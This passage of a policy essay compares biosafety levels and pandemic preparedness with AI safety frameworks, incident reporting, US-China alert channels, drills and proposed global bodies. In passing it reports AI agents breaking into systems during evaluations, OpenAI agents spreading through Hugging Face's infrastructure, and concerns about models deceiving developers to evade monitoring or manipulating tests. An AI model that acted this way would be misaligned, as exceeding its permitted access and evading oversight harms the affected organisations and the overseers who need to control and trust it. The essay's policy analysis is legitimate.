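Rozell doubted that any assessment would settle the flu dispute, but thought one might be most useful for providing a common language. AI researchers could start building their own by agreeing on the unit of activity, what counts as an escape, when spread is uncontrolled and which safeguards might fail together. Until they do, a single estimate of AI accident risk will mostly reflect its author's assumptions, and readers will need to see every input to judge it.

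The formula is already useful for comparing precautions because its terms multiply. If a laboratory halves the chance of an escape and changes nothing else, it halves the expected harm, whether Fouchier or Lipsitch is right about the other terms. Similarly, an AI developer could run the same test with and without open internet access and compare how often the AI takes unauthorized actions, without knowing how likely a catastrophe is.

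## Biosafety levels as the model for AI safety levels

Biologists use four biosafety levels to match a laboratory's precautions to the danger of its work. In September 2023 Anthropic borrowed the idea for its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which require stricter safeguards for more capable models. The company has revised the scheme many times since, and in 2026 it dropped the promise that most resembled laboratory practice.

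### The four levels

The CDC and NIH set out the biosafety levels in their laboratory manual. Each level keeps the precautions of the one below and adds more, as Lab Manager explains.

| Level | Typical work | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood microbes that do not consistently make healthy adults ill | Basic good practice, such as washing hands and not eating at the bench |
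| BSL-2 | Microbes of moderate danger, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that could splash or create a mist |
| BSL-3 | Microbes that can kill people who inhale them, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | Cabinets for all open work, two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inwards |
| BSL-4 | Deadly microbes that often have no vaccine or treatment, such as Ebola virus | Air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets, filtered exhaust, sterilised waste, an isolated zone |

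A biosafety level describes the precautions for a particular kind of work, so the same microbe can need different levels for different tasks. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the CDC advised laboratories to run routine diagnostic tests at BSL-2 but to grow the virus at BSL-3.

Scientists choose the level through a risk assessment. According to the manual's section on *Biological Risk Assessment*, they ask what makes the microbe hazardous, which activities could expose someone to it, how likely an exposure is to cause an infection, and how serious that infection would be. For well-known pathogens, they can begin with the manual's *Agent Summary Statements*, which recommend precautions for specific activities but are not meant to replace an assessment. WHO's own manual sorted microbes into risk groups, and readers came to believe that a microbe's risk group determined the level of the laboratory,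 although the risk also depends on the procedure and the competence of the staff.

Responsibility falls first on the laboratory's director and lead scientists, who share it with their institution's biosafety committee. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* is advisory and describes itself as "not intended to be a regulatory document", although an earlier edition noted that laws had sometimes made compliance mandatory. In the United States, the CDC and the Department of Agriculture inspect laboratories that hold any pathogen or toxin on a list of especially dangerous ones, and they can suspend a laboratory's permission to work with them. A private laboratory that holds none of these and takes no federal grants may never have a federal biosafety inspection.

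Biosafety levels govern how scientists do an experiment but seldom whether they should do it. Both teams that made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets worked with enhanced BSL-3 precautions. Their critics mostly objected to the experiments themselves, and governments had to address that objection through separate rules on funding.

### From a threshold to a promise

Anthropic (2023) described its AI safety levels (ASLs) as "modeled loosely" on biosafety levels in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. ASL-1 covered systems that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered systems that showed early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliably to be much use, and the company placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at this level. It defined ASL-3 in detail and left the definition of ASL-4 for later.

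The first of the policy's four steps was to set a capability threshold. A model crossed the ASL-3 threshold, for example, if access to it would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with having only search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined those signs as succeeding at half of a set of test tasks.

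The second step was evaluation. Anthropic would test its models for warning signs during training, and it would count abilities that further training could bring out for less than 1% of the original training cost. A thief could afford that much, so testing only the finished model would have underestimated the danger.

The third was a set of safeguards. The company had to make the model's weights hard for criminals to steal and expensive even for states to steal. It also had to detect misuse by customers and, before release, have experts try to get the model to help them cause a catastrophe.

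Finally, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models were about to outgrow its safeguards. Biologists work under the same constraint, since they cannot grow Ebola virus without a BSL-4 laboratory, however important the experiment.

Anthropic meant an ASL to describe a set of precautions, but at first it also allowed the phrase "ASL-3 model", as if the level belonged to the model. WHO had noticed the same confusion among its readers. Since October 2024, Anthropic has used "ASL" to refer only to safeguards.

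In the same revision, Anthropic decided that the self-copying abilities it had first chosen, the part of the scheme closest to a lab leak, did not require ASL-3 safeguards after all. It made them a trigger for further testing instead, and added a threshold for AI that could greatly speed up AI research.

### The promise becomes conditional

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, as a precaution for Claude Opus 4. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), updated that month, Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It regards its use of ASL-3 as a success for the policy, because having to comply pushed it to build better filters for dangerous requests about biology.

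In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise and gave three reasons (Anthropic, 2026). Tests had left it unsure whether its models had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

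Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), what the company will do depends on its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
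| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close competitor with weak safeguards. Anthropic had this case most in mind, since it argued that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. The argument is partly reasonable, because one company's pause does nothing about another's models. But Anthropic had already rejected the same excuse in a 2023 footnote, which said that danger from other companies' models would not make danger from its own acceptable. Biosafety rules also don't let a laboratory director skip the air filters because a rival laboratory has none.

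Critics thought Anthropic had broken a commitment. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that some outsiders now considered any AI company's safety promises worthless. Anthropic clarified in April that it was still free to pause whenever it thought it should, and it did pause some work in August. But being free to pause is a much weaker safeguard than being required to, because a company under commercial pressure can choose not to.

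Anthropic also stopped writing fixed lists of safeguards for future levels, which it had found too rigid. It now asks what a developer would have to argue and which attackers the argument must cover. This is closer to how biosafety works than the original scheme, since the manual also puts risk assessment ahead of any list. But the change leaves more room for lenient assessments, and Anthropic conducts its own.

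### CB-1, CB-2 and a threshold met in advance

Anthropic now uses separate labels for what a model can do in chemistry and biology. A model at CB-1 could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 covers new weapons, with potential for damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". The labels grade the hazard, as WHO's risk groups do, while ASLs still grade the precautions.

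In June 2026 Anthropic placed its Mythos 5 model at CB-1. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In September it reported that Claude Opus 5.5 did not reach CB-2 either.

Two weeks before the June judgement, Anthropic reworded CB-2, explaining that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). The old version covered models that could significantly help attackers such as a moderately resourced team with expert support. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model must now be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the new test sounds harder to meet. The company may have had good scientific reasons for the change, but outsiders would find them easier to accept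 if someone else had set the threshold.

The threshold for speeding up AI research is met when AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve, compared with 2018 to 2024. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

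Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. Acting on a forecast is also good biosafety practice, since a laboratory installs its filters before the virus arrives. Under the 2026 policy, meeting the threshold calls for better security, closer monitoring of Anthropic's own AI development and, when Anthropic redacts important parts of its risk report, an outside review. But it does not by itself require a pause, and whether Anthropic must delay anything still depends on its competitors.

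### OpenAI's version without the biology

OpenAI published its own graded scheme, the Preparedness Framework, a few months after Anthropic's. The framework now has two main levels. A model rated High could make existing ways to cause severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model rated Critical could create entirely new ways to cause severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while developing it.

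OpenAI does not appear to claim that it modeled these levels on biosafety levels. The first version of its framework rated risks low, medium, high or critical. Security engineers use the same words to rate software flaws, though that may be a coincidence. OpenAI's scheme serves much the same purpose as Anthropic's, so the case for graded safeguards does not depend on whether AI resembles a pathogen.

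### Measuring the hazard after making it

A biologist usually knows a good deal about a pathogen before handling it, but an AI developer has to train a model before anyone can measure what it can do. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, while the higher AI safety levels (ASLs) would cover systems nobody had built. It compared the task to "building the airplane while flying it".

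Biologists also sometimes work with a virus before they know exactly how dangerous it is, as with the COVID-19 virus in January 2020 or a virus they have just altered. They can start with strict precautions and relax them as they learn more. An AI company could do the same by training every new model under the safeguards for the level above the one it expects. That would be expensive, and for the highest levels it is impossible if RAND is right about security. Governments can build a BSL-4 laboratory to study Ebola using a known design, but nobody yet has an equivalent design for the most dangerous AI.

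Risk measurements are also less reliable for AI than for pathogens. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. It therefore can't argue that the risk is low, but passing the tests does not show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials with human participants would provide better evidence, but stronger models are available by the time researchers finish one. Anthropic also warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

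### Customers and thieves

A biosafety level protects staff and neighbours from accidental infection. The manual treats theft separately, under biosecurity. Laboratories also do not sell samples of their most dangerous viruses to the public.

AI companies sell access to their most capable models, so most of the ASL-3 safeguards are meant to stop customers from misusing a model and thieves from copying it. These threats need different defences, because a thief who has the weights can remove a filter that refuses questions about weapons. Anthropic recognised this in its 2024 revision by splitting ASL-3 into a security standard and a deployment standard.

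The tests also need containment. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened during evaluations, before anyone could use the results to choose safeguards. A biology laboratory avoids this problem by setting the biosafety level before the experiment starts. Anthropic's 2023 policy listed a model escaping during internal use among its containment risks, but it relied on evaluations to determine how much containment a model needed.

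### Who can change the rules

The CDC and NIH have published six editions of their biosafety manual since 1984, and more than 200 scientists and other professionals contributed to the latest. Anthropic published eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026. Frequent revision is sensible because AI changes faster than microbiology. But a laboratory director cannot rewrite an inconvenient rule in the manual, whereas Anthropic's board can approve a new policy on the advice of the company's chief executive. In May 2025, the month ASL-3 safeguards first took effect, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

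Anthropic publishes some of its own failures. In 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the added risk to be minimal, then doubled the permitted interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed work. No inspector reviewed either decision, though one might have agreed with both.

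Outside scrutiny has grown since then. METR's reviewers saw a private version of Anthropic's risk report and other confidential data, though the company could redact what they published. METR also studied how fast Anthropic is developing AI, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a co-founder, Sam McCandlish, admitting that heavy redactions made that study harder for others to check. METR can publish its disagreement but can't stop a release. The United States has no comprehensive federal rules for audits or for halting deployment, according to the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*.

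### A borrowed name

The name "AI Safety Level" may make the scheme seem more established than it is. Someone who knows that BSL-3 means sealed rooms and filtered air could easily assume that ASL-3 is an equally settled standard, or that a public body wrote it.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) borrows the naming of biosafety levels without the system behind it. It proposes sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4, by how much the data could help an AI model learn to design dangerous pathogens. Most biological data would be at BDL-0, with no restrictions. BDL-4 would cover data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity.

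The BDL name refers to biosafety levels, but Bloomfield and colleagues write that there is "no other relationship between the two systems". For example, BDL-4 data need not come from a BSL-4 laboratory. Two pages later, they do compare the two, explaining that their levels, like the rules for laboratories, would give legitimate researchers regulated access while limiting misuse. This similarity is real but very general, since it applies to any system that restricts access to something dangerous but useful.

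The proposal presents the levels as hypotheses, although a label like "BDL-4" doesn't convey that uncertainty. Early experiments support the basic idea, since two biological models did worse on tasks involving viruses when trained without viral data. But the higher levels rest on the assumption that data on what a virus does are more dangerous than its genetic sequence, and some models can already predict how well viral variants will do from sequences alone. If that approach works widely, the levels will need revising.

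In one respect the proposal is more like biosafety than Anthropic's scheme is. It would restrict the hazardous material before anyone trains a model on it, just as biosafety requires precautions before an experiment begins.

### A scheme that did not need a law

Anthropic could adopt graded levels in 2023 without waiting for Congress, and it hoped competitors would copy them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published broadly similar frameworks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Legislators found it easier to require what companies were already doing.

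Biosafety also began with voluntary guidance in the manual, and Congress did not require laboratories to register their most dangerous pathogens until 2002, after the anthrax letters. On this view, critics who fault ASLs for being voluntary are comparing a young scheme with a mature one.

But government agencies backed the early biosafety manual, and one of them funded much of the research. Voluntary AI levels depend on companies that compete with one another, and the 2026 rewrite shows how competition can weaken those levels before a law is in place. The new laws require developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but they do not set a common scale of safeguards that every developer must meet, whereas a biosafety level sets requirements for every laboratory working at it.

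## Pandemic preparedness as a template for AI policy

Laboratories and AI companies use safety levels to keep something dangerous from getting out. Preparedness covers the cases where that fails. Before an emergency begins, a country builds the capacity to detect it, limit it and recover from it. Since COVID-19, people who want governments to prepare for AI accidents have borrowed parts of pandemic preparedness, and in 2023 the British government explicitly modelled an AI body on a pandemic institution.

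Preparedness combines several jobs, and AI policy has a counterpart for each, though some exist only on paper.

| Job | In public health | For AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Doctors and laboratories report cases | A few reporting laws, and outside testing that companies allow |
| Notification across borders | A 24-hour rule under the International Health Regulations | A US–China channel without published rules |
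| Exercises | National drills such as Crimson Contagion | Small tabletop games |
| Countermeasures | Vaccines that governments fund and order early | Mostly proposals |
| Standing body | WHO | A UN scientific panel, and Gates's proposal for something stronger |

### Reporting accidents

In most countries the law requires doctors to report certain infections, including single cases that never spread. One of the closest AI equivalents is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, which requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act also requires the makers of the most capable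 general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

California's law sets a high bar for what counts as an incident. A loss of control or a theft of model weights counts only if somebody dies or is injured. A health ministry that counted only deaths would learn about most outbreaks too late to stop them. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any casualties, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so the law would cover it only under the deception provision, if at all.

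Doctors also lose little by reporting a case of disease, but an AI company that reports a failure may lose customers, face lawsuits and give competitors a clue about what it is building. Governments face a similar problem when they report outbreaks, because other countries may turn away their travellers and exports. Public health officials have never fully solved this problem, so AI regulators should not expect honest reports just because the law requires them.

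Testing by outside evaluators such as METR and Britain's AI Security Institute is somewhat like testing sewage for viruses, which can reveal an infection before anyone sees a doctor. But these evaluators can generally test unreleased models only when a company gives them access, while a city can test its own sewage at any time.

### Telling other countries

Under the International Health Regulations, a country that finds an alarming event has 48 hours to assess it by asking four questions. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread abroad? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. WHO's head can then convene outside experts and, after hearing their advice, declare an international emergency.

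The system worked poorly in 2020. WHO's office in China learned of the Wuhan outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice on a city website. The outside experts were split when they first met in January, and WHO declared an emergency on 30 January. Many governments then did little until March. The Independent Panel, which reviewed the response for WHO, later called February a lost month. The panel's *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026) credits the 2024 amendments to the Regulations with strengthening early detection, but no amendment can make a government act on a warning.

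No treaty creates a similar duty for AI. The closest equivalent is an emergency channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 meeting in California, where both governments seemed serious about a "red phone" for AI emergencies. At follow-up talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls. Later that year, the two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. Officials revived the idea of an emergency channel in May 2026, after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

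The September announcements gave few details about the US-China communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which use different names for the technology. The White House wrote of "SI incidents", using Donald Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese State Council wrote of "AI incidents". According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would disclose.

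On 12 November the US and Chinese governments were still developing their direct alert channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen a week later. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that they agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The leaders also promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* noted no major breakthrough. Neither government appears to have published rules for the channel.

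VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts who disagreed about what should trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, thought an alert would likely be triggered if an AI agent broke into a website or other online resource in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly qualify under Triolo's description but probably not under Chan's. Triolo added that before either government could warn the other, it would need to make its own companies report serious incidents.

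The threshold for reporting matters more than the deadline. Even a short deadline might have helped little in July, since OpenAI announced its part in the attack about a day after discovering it. A rule that also covered near-misses might have produced a warning weeks earlier, when OpenAI staff first noticed agents reaching the internet.

A channel between two rivals also lacks an intermediary like WHO, which can follow up a rumour under the Health Regulations and ask a government to confirm it. If Washington asks Beijing about a suspected AI accident, Beijing has to consider whether the real aim is to learn about Chinese capabilities. Triolo thought the channel might survive periods of tension, depending on how well it protected sensitive information. It would also include only two countries, while the Regulations were written for 196. VOA reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent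 breached one of its government's health-data portals, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have given Canberra any information.

### Rehearsing a loss of control

A drill can show who would be in charge in an emergency before one happens, as the Crimson Contagion exercise did for the US health department in 2019.

AI drills have been much smaller. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran what it described as the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents, with more than 50 experts from government and industry. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented crisis instead of moving staff and equipment. RAND has run loss-of-control games, in which players acting as senior US officials face cyberattacks by AI agents that nobody controls. No government appears to have reported a loss-of-control drill that involved dozens of agencies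 and companies, as the flu exercise Crimson Contagion did.

The attack on Hugging Face would make a good scenario for a drill, which companies could run without waiting for a law. A one-afternoon drill might have revealed OpenAI's poor internal communication, or that safeguards would stop Hugging Face from analysing the attack with American models.

Designing a drill about a much more capable AI system is harder. Flu planners could use death and infection rates from past pandemics, but scenario writers have to decide how capable a rogue AI is and what goals it has, and players may learn only how to beat that imagined system. Drills also help only if officials have time to fix the problems they find, and officials did not have enough time before COVID-19.

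### Countermeasures before the emergency

Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme of 2020, is the most popular model for spending quickly on a solution. The government committed more than $10 billion and backed several types of vaccine in case some failed. It also paid for factories to start production during trials, so that doses would be ready if the results were good. US regulators authorised the first vaccine, Pfizer's, in December 2020, 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Pfizer had taken an advance order from the government but no money for development.

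The 100 Days Mission, which Britain proposed to the G7 in 2021, aims to cut the time it takes to develop a vaccine to about a hundred days. Its supporters want scientists to develop prototype vaccines for families of viruses, then adapt the closest one when a new virus from one of those families appears.

People have proposed crash programmes for AI too. In 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has published a plan to use AI to rewrite widely used open-source software in a programming language that prevents a common class of security flaws.

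The software plan is much more like a vaccine programme. A repaired flaw stays repaired whether the attacker is a criminal, a spy or an escaped AI agent, and engineers can check the repair. A government could therefore promise to pay for each program that passes the check, as it promised to pay for vaccines that passed their trials. It can't do that for a method of keeping a superhuman AI under control, because there is no agreed test of whether such a method works. It can still fund research, but research was only the first stage of Warp Speed, which could build on decades of work on vaccines.

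The time available to respond also differs. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems within hours. A remedy that took 100 days would be useless against such an attack, so defenders would have to install it beforehand. This is closer to vaccinating children against measles than to developing a vaccine during a pandemic.

A defensive programme could also create the danger it prepares for. Critics make this argument about gain-of-function research, and it could apply to AI because a system that finds the flaws in a hospital's software could help an attacker too.

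### Britain copies its Vaccine Taskforce

Britain's Vaccine Taskforce bought the country's vaccines during COVID-19. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who invested in drug companies, chaired it from May 2020 and reported directly to the prime minister. She and her team of scientists, industry specialists and civil servants ordered several types of vaccine before anyone knew which would work. Britain authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December 2020, before any other Western country.

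In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a UK taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The government wrote that the taskforce would be "modelled on the success of the COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce". It would combine experts from government and industry and report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to Computer Weekly's *UK taskforce set to drive generative AI safety and opportunities*.

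Safety was only part of the taskforce's original job. The April announcement focused more on "sovereign capability" (Britain's own ability to build and use these models) and on spreading their use through the economy. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Like Bingham, he was an investor from outside the civil service. He invested in technology and had recently written an essay urging companies to slow the race towards "God-like AI". Sunak described the team as "empowered with authority and agility" in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

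Hogarth recruited researchers from universities and AI companies, and Yoshua Bengio joined an advisory board alongside national-security officials. The government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023 and turned it into a permanent AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. The institute's own hacking test went wrong in 2026.

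So Britain copied the early money, the outside experts and the single leader with access to the prime minister. All three seem to have helped, since a government that had employed very few frontier AI specialists was soon testing the world's leading models.

Hogarth's AI taskforce was modelled on Bingham's vaccine taskforce, but it had no equivalent product to buy. Bingham's team knew what it wanted, and regulators could tell from clinical trials whether a vaccine worked. Hogarth's taskforce became a testing laboratory, which is useful, but in pandemic terms its work is surveillance. Its inspectors can find faults in an AI model but have no remedy for them.

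Britain also had less to bargain with when dealing with AI companies. Vaccine makers wanted large advance orders, and the Vaccine Taskforce had billions of pounds to spend, but the leading AI companies did not need £100 million. They voluntarily let the institute test unreleased models, perhaps because its work is useful to them or because they want to avoid stricter rules. The Vaccine Taskforce could also finish its job, and the government folded it into permanent agencies in 2022, after most adults had been vaccinated, whereas AI testers have to start again with every new model.

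### Gates's global body

In an August 2026 essay, Bill Gates proposed new national institutions and an international one. He thinks nobody has a coordinated plan for the AI transition, according to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026). He wrote that countries that set up their own AI authorities "will still be exposed to risks that cross borders" (quoted in Washington Examiner's *Bill Gates calls for creation of global body*).

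Gates has spent years working with WHO, but according to the Michael Dukakis Institute, which promotes its own plans for governing AI, his models for the new body are nuclear inspections, the regulation of international aviation and the agreements that protected the ozone layer. All three restrict what people make or operate. WHO mostly coordinates and advises once a disease has appeared, and its experts need a government's permission to enter a country. Gates, a well-known advocate of pandemic preparedness, therefore wants something closer to prevention for AI.

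The idea is older than his essay. In the spring of 2023, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an agency for superintelligence like the one for nuclear energy, and the UN secretary-general soon supported them (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Others suggested copying the UN's climate panel or its aviation agency. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but it only assesses evidence.

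The American government is the main obstacle to a global AI body. At the Shenzhen meeting in November, Trump spoke against any "globalist" regulation of AI and said the United States would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Trump's administration also rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations and took the United States out of WHO in January 2026. A global AI body without the country that hosts most of the leading developers could study the problem but would have little to inspect.

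### A pandemic treaty that nobody can ratify yet

An international agreement can take years even after a disaster. WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than three years after deciding to negotiate one. Countries still cannot sign or ratify it, because they left the hardest part for an annex they have not yet agreed on.

The annex covers a trade in which countries that find a dangerous new pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences in return for a fair share of the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Under the Agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of their production during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

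Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline, and WHO (2026) announced that they needed more time. Richer countries want users to be able to obtain sequences anonymously. Developing countries object because nobody could then make an anonymous user share a vaccine, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. In September, delegates were still discussing how to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). In November, Anne-Claire Amprou, a French ambassador with long experience of global health, joined the leadership of the talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Members now aim to finish the annex in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize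 Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). The Agreement will then need 60 ratifications to take effect.

AI negotiators would face a similar argument about access. Countries with no frontier developers will want the best defensive tools, such as models that find and repair security flaws. In the pandemic talks, poorer countries can bargain with pathogen samples, because the next outbreak may start on their territory and vaccine makers will need the virus. In AI, the same few companies hold both the dangerous models and most of the tools for defending against them, so most countries have much less to trade. Any treaty also couldn't depend on a list of current models, because the list would soon be out of date.

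### The country that ranked first

Just before COVID-19, in October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security tried to measure which countries were ready for a pandemic by publishing the first Global Health Security Index. According to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*, the index scored 195 countries on 140 questions in six categories, and it counted, among other things, whether a country rehearsed its plans. The United States came first and Britain second.

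By June 2020 both were among the worst-hit countries in the world. Vietnam and New Zealand did far better than their scores suggested, and Fiji, which the index had ranked among the least prepared, had virtually eliminated the virus, according to *Should policy makers trust composite indices?*. The finding in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* covers the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

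*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' preparedness scores with their COVID-19 deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. Countries that scored higher on the index tended to have more deaths. The correlation was 0.31, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none, so the scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in deaths (0.31 squared). The Joint External Evaluation, which is based on visits by outside experts, did no better, with a correlation of 0.37.

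Later data were kinder to the index. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, repeated the comparison for the major EU countries and Britain at different dates:

| Deaths counted up to | Correlation between score and deaths per person |
|---|---|
| Early in the pandemic | 0.52 (better-prepared countries did worse) |
| End of 2020 | None |
| July 2021 | −0.55 (better-prepared countries did better) |

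Vaccines may explain part of the reversal, since rich countries with strong health systems got them first. The early results were also biased against some high scorers, because wealthy countries tend to have more international travellers, older populations and more complete death records, all of which raise reported deaths. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the index, adjusted for age and uncounted deaths and found that better-prepared countries did have lower excess mortality. The United States still did much worse than expected from its score.

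The index therefore measured real capacity, but it was a poor guide to which governments would use it. The United States had the laboratories, the experts and a recent national drill. An AI preparedness index that counted safety institutes, reporting laws and published plans could easily have the same flaw. Britain and the United States would probably score well again. Their scores would not show whether an official would order a company to shut down a profitable model on uncertain evidence, which may be the decision that matters most. The index might also miss exposure, because the countries with the most AI expertise are also where the most powerful models are trained and tested.

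### If the first disaster is the last

A response plan is useful only if somebody survives to carry it out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that people cannot manage existential risks by trial and error, because they would have no chance to learn from the error. If he is right, policymakers who copy pandemic preparedness will pick up the wrong habit of relying on failures to improve. Governments handled COVID-19 badly in early 2020, improved, and can hope to do better in the next pandemic. People who think AI could cause extinction want to prevent the first such event, and they see drills and stockpiles as at best a supplement to prevention.

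In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will suddenly escape human control and expect it to spread gradually through the economy. They therefore favour resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover. Better cybersecurity and incident reporting, for example, are useful in almost any future. They also warn that restricting advanced AI to a few companies would create single points of failure and weaken the defences that many independent developers could provide.

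A rough calculation shows how much the choice between preparing for an AI disaster and preventing extinction depends on the chance of extinction. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI disaster that kills ten million people, and a response plan would halve the deaths. The plan would save 500,000 lives on average. Suppose the same money could instead buy prevention that removes a tenth of the chance of extinction. With eight billion people alive, prevention would save more lives on average if that chance is above 0.0625%, or about one in 1,600. Someone who puts it at 2% should clearly choose prevention, while someone equally concerned about disasters who puts it at one in a million should choose the response plan.

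In practice, preparedness and prevention overlap. Reports of small accidents help engineers prevent larger ones, and a company that has practised shutting down its models may be able to stop a loss of control before it becomes irreversible. People could learn from the AI accidents of 2026 because all of them were survivable, but those accidents do not show that a much more capable system would also fail in a small, visible way first.

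Prevention is also more likely to work for AI than for disease. Nobody can stop viruses from evolving in bats, so health officials have to prepare for pandemics however careful laboratories are. Every frontier AI model, by contrast, exists because a company decided to train it. Leah Siskind argues in The National Interest that AI models "are not forces of nature", and that each of the human decisions behind OpenAI's accident was "reviewable and preventable". A government that copied the whole pandemic template would be treating AI as a natural hazard. Preparedness is most necessary for models whose weights are already public, because nobody can withdraw them.

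## Contagion as a model of AI that copies itself

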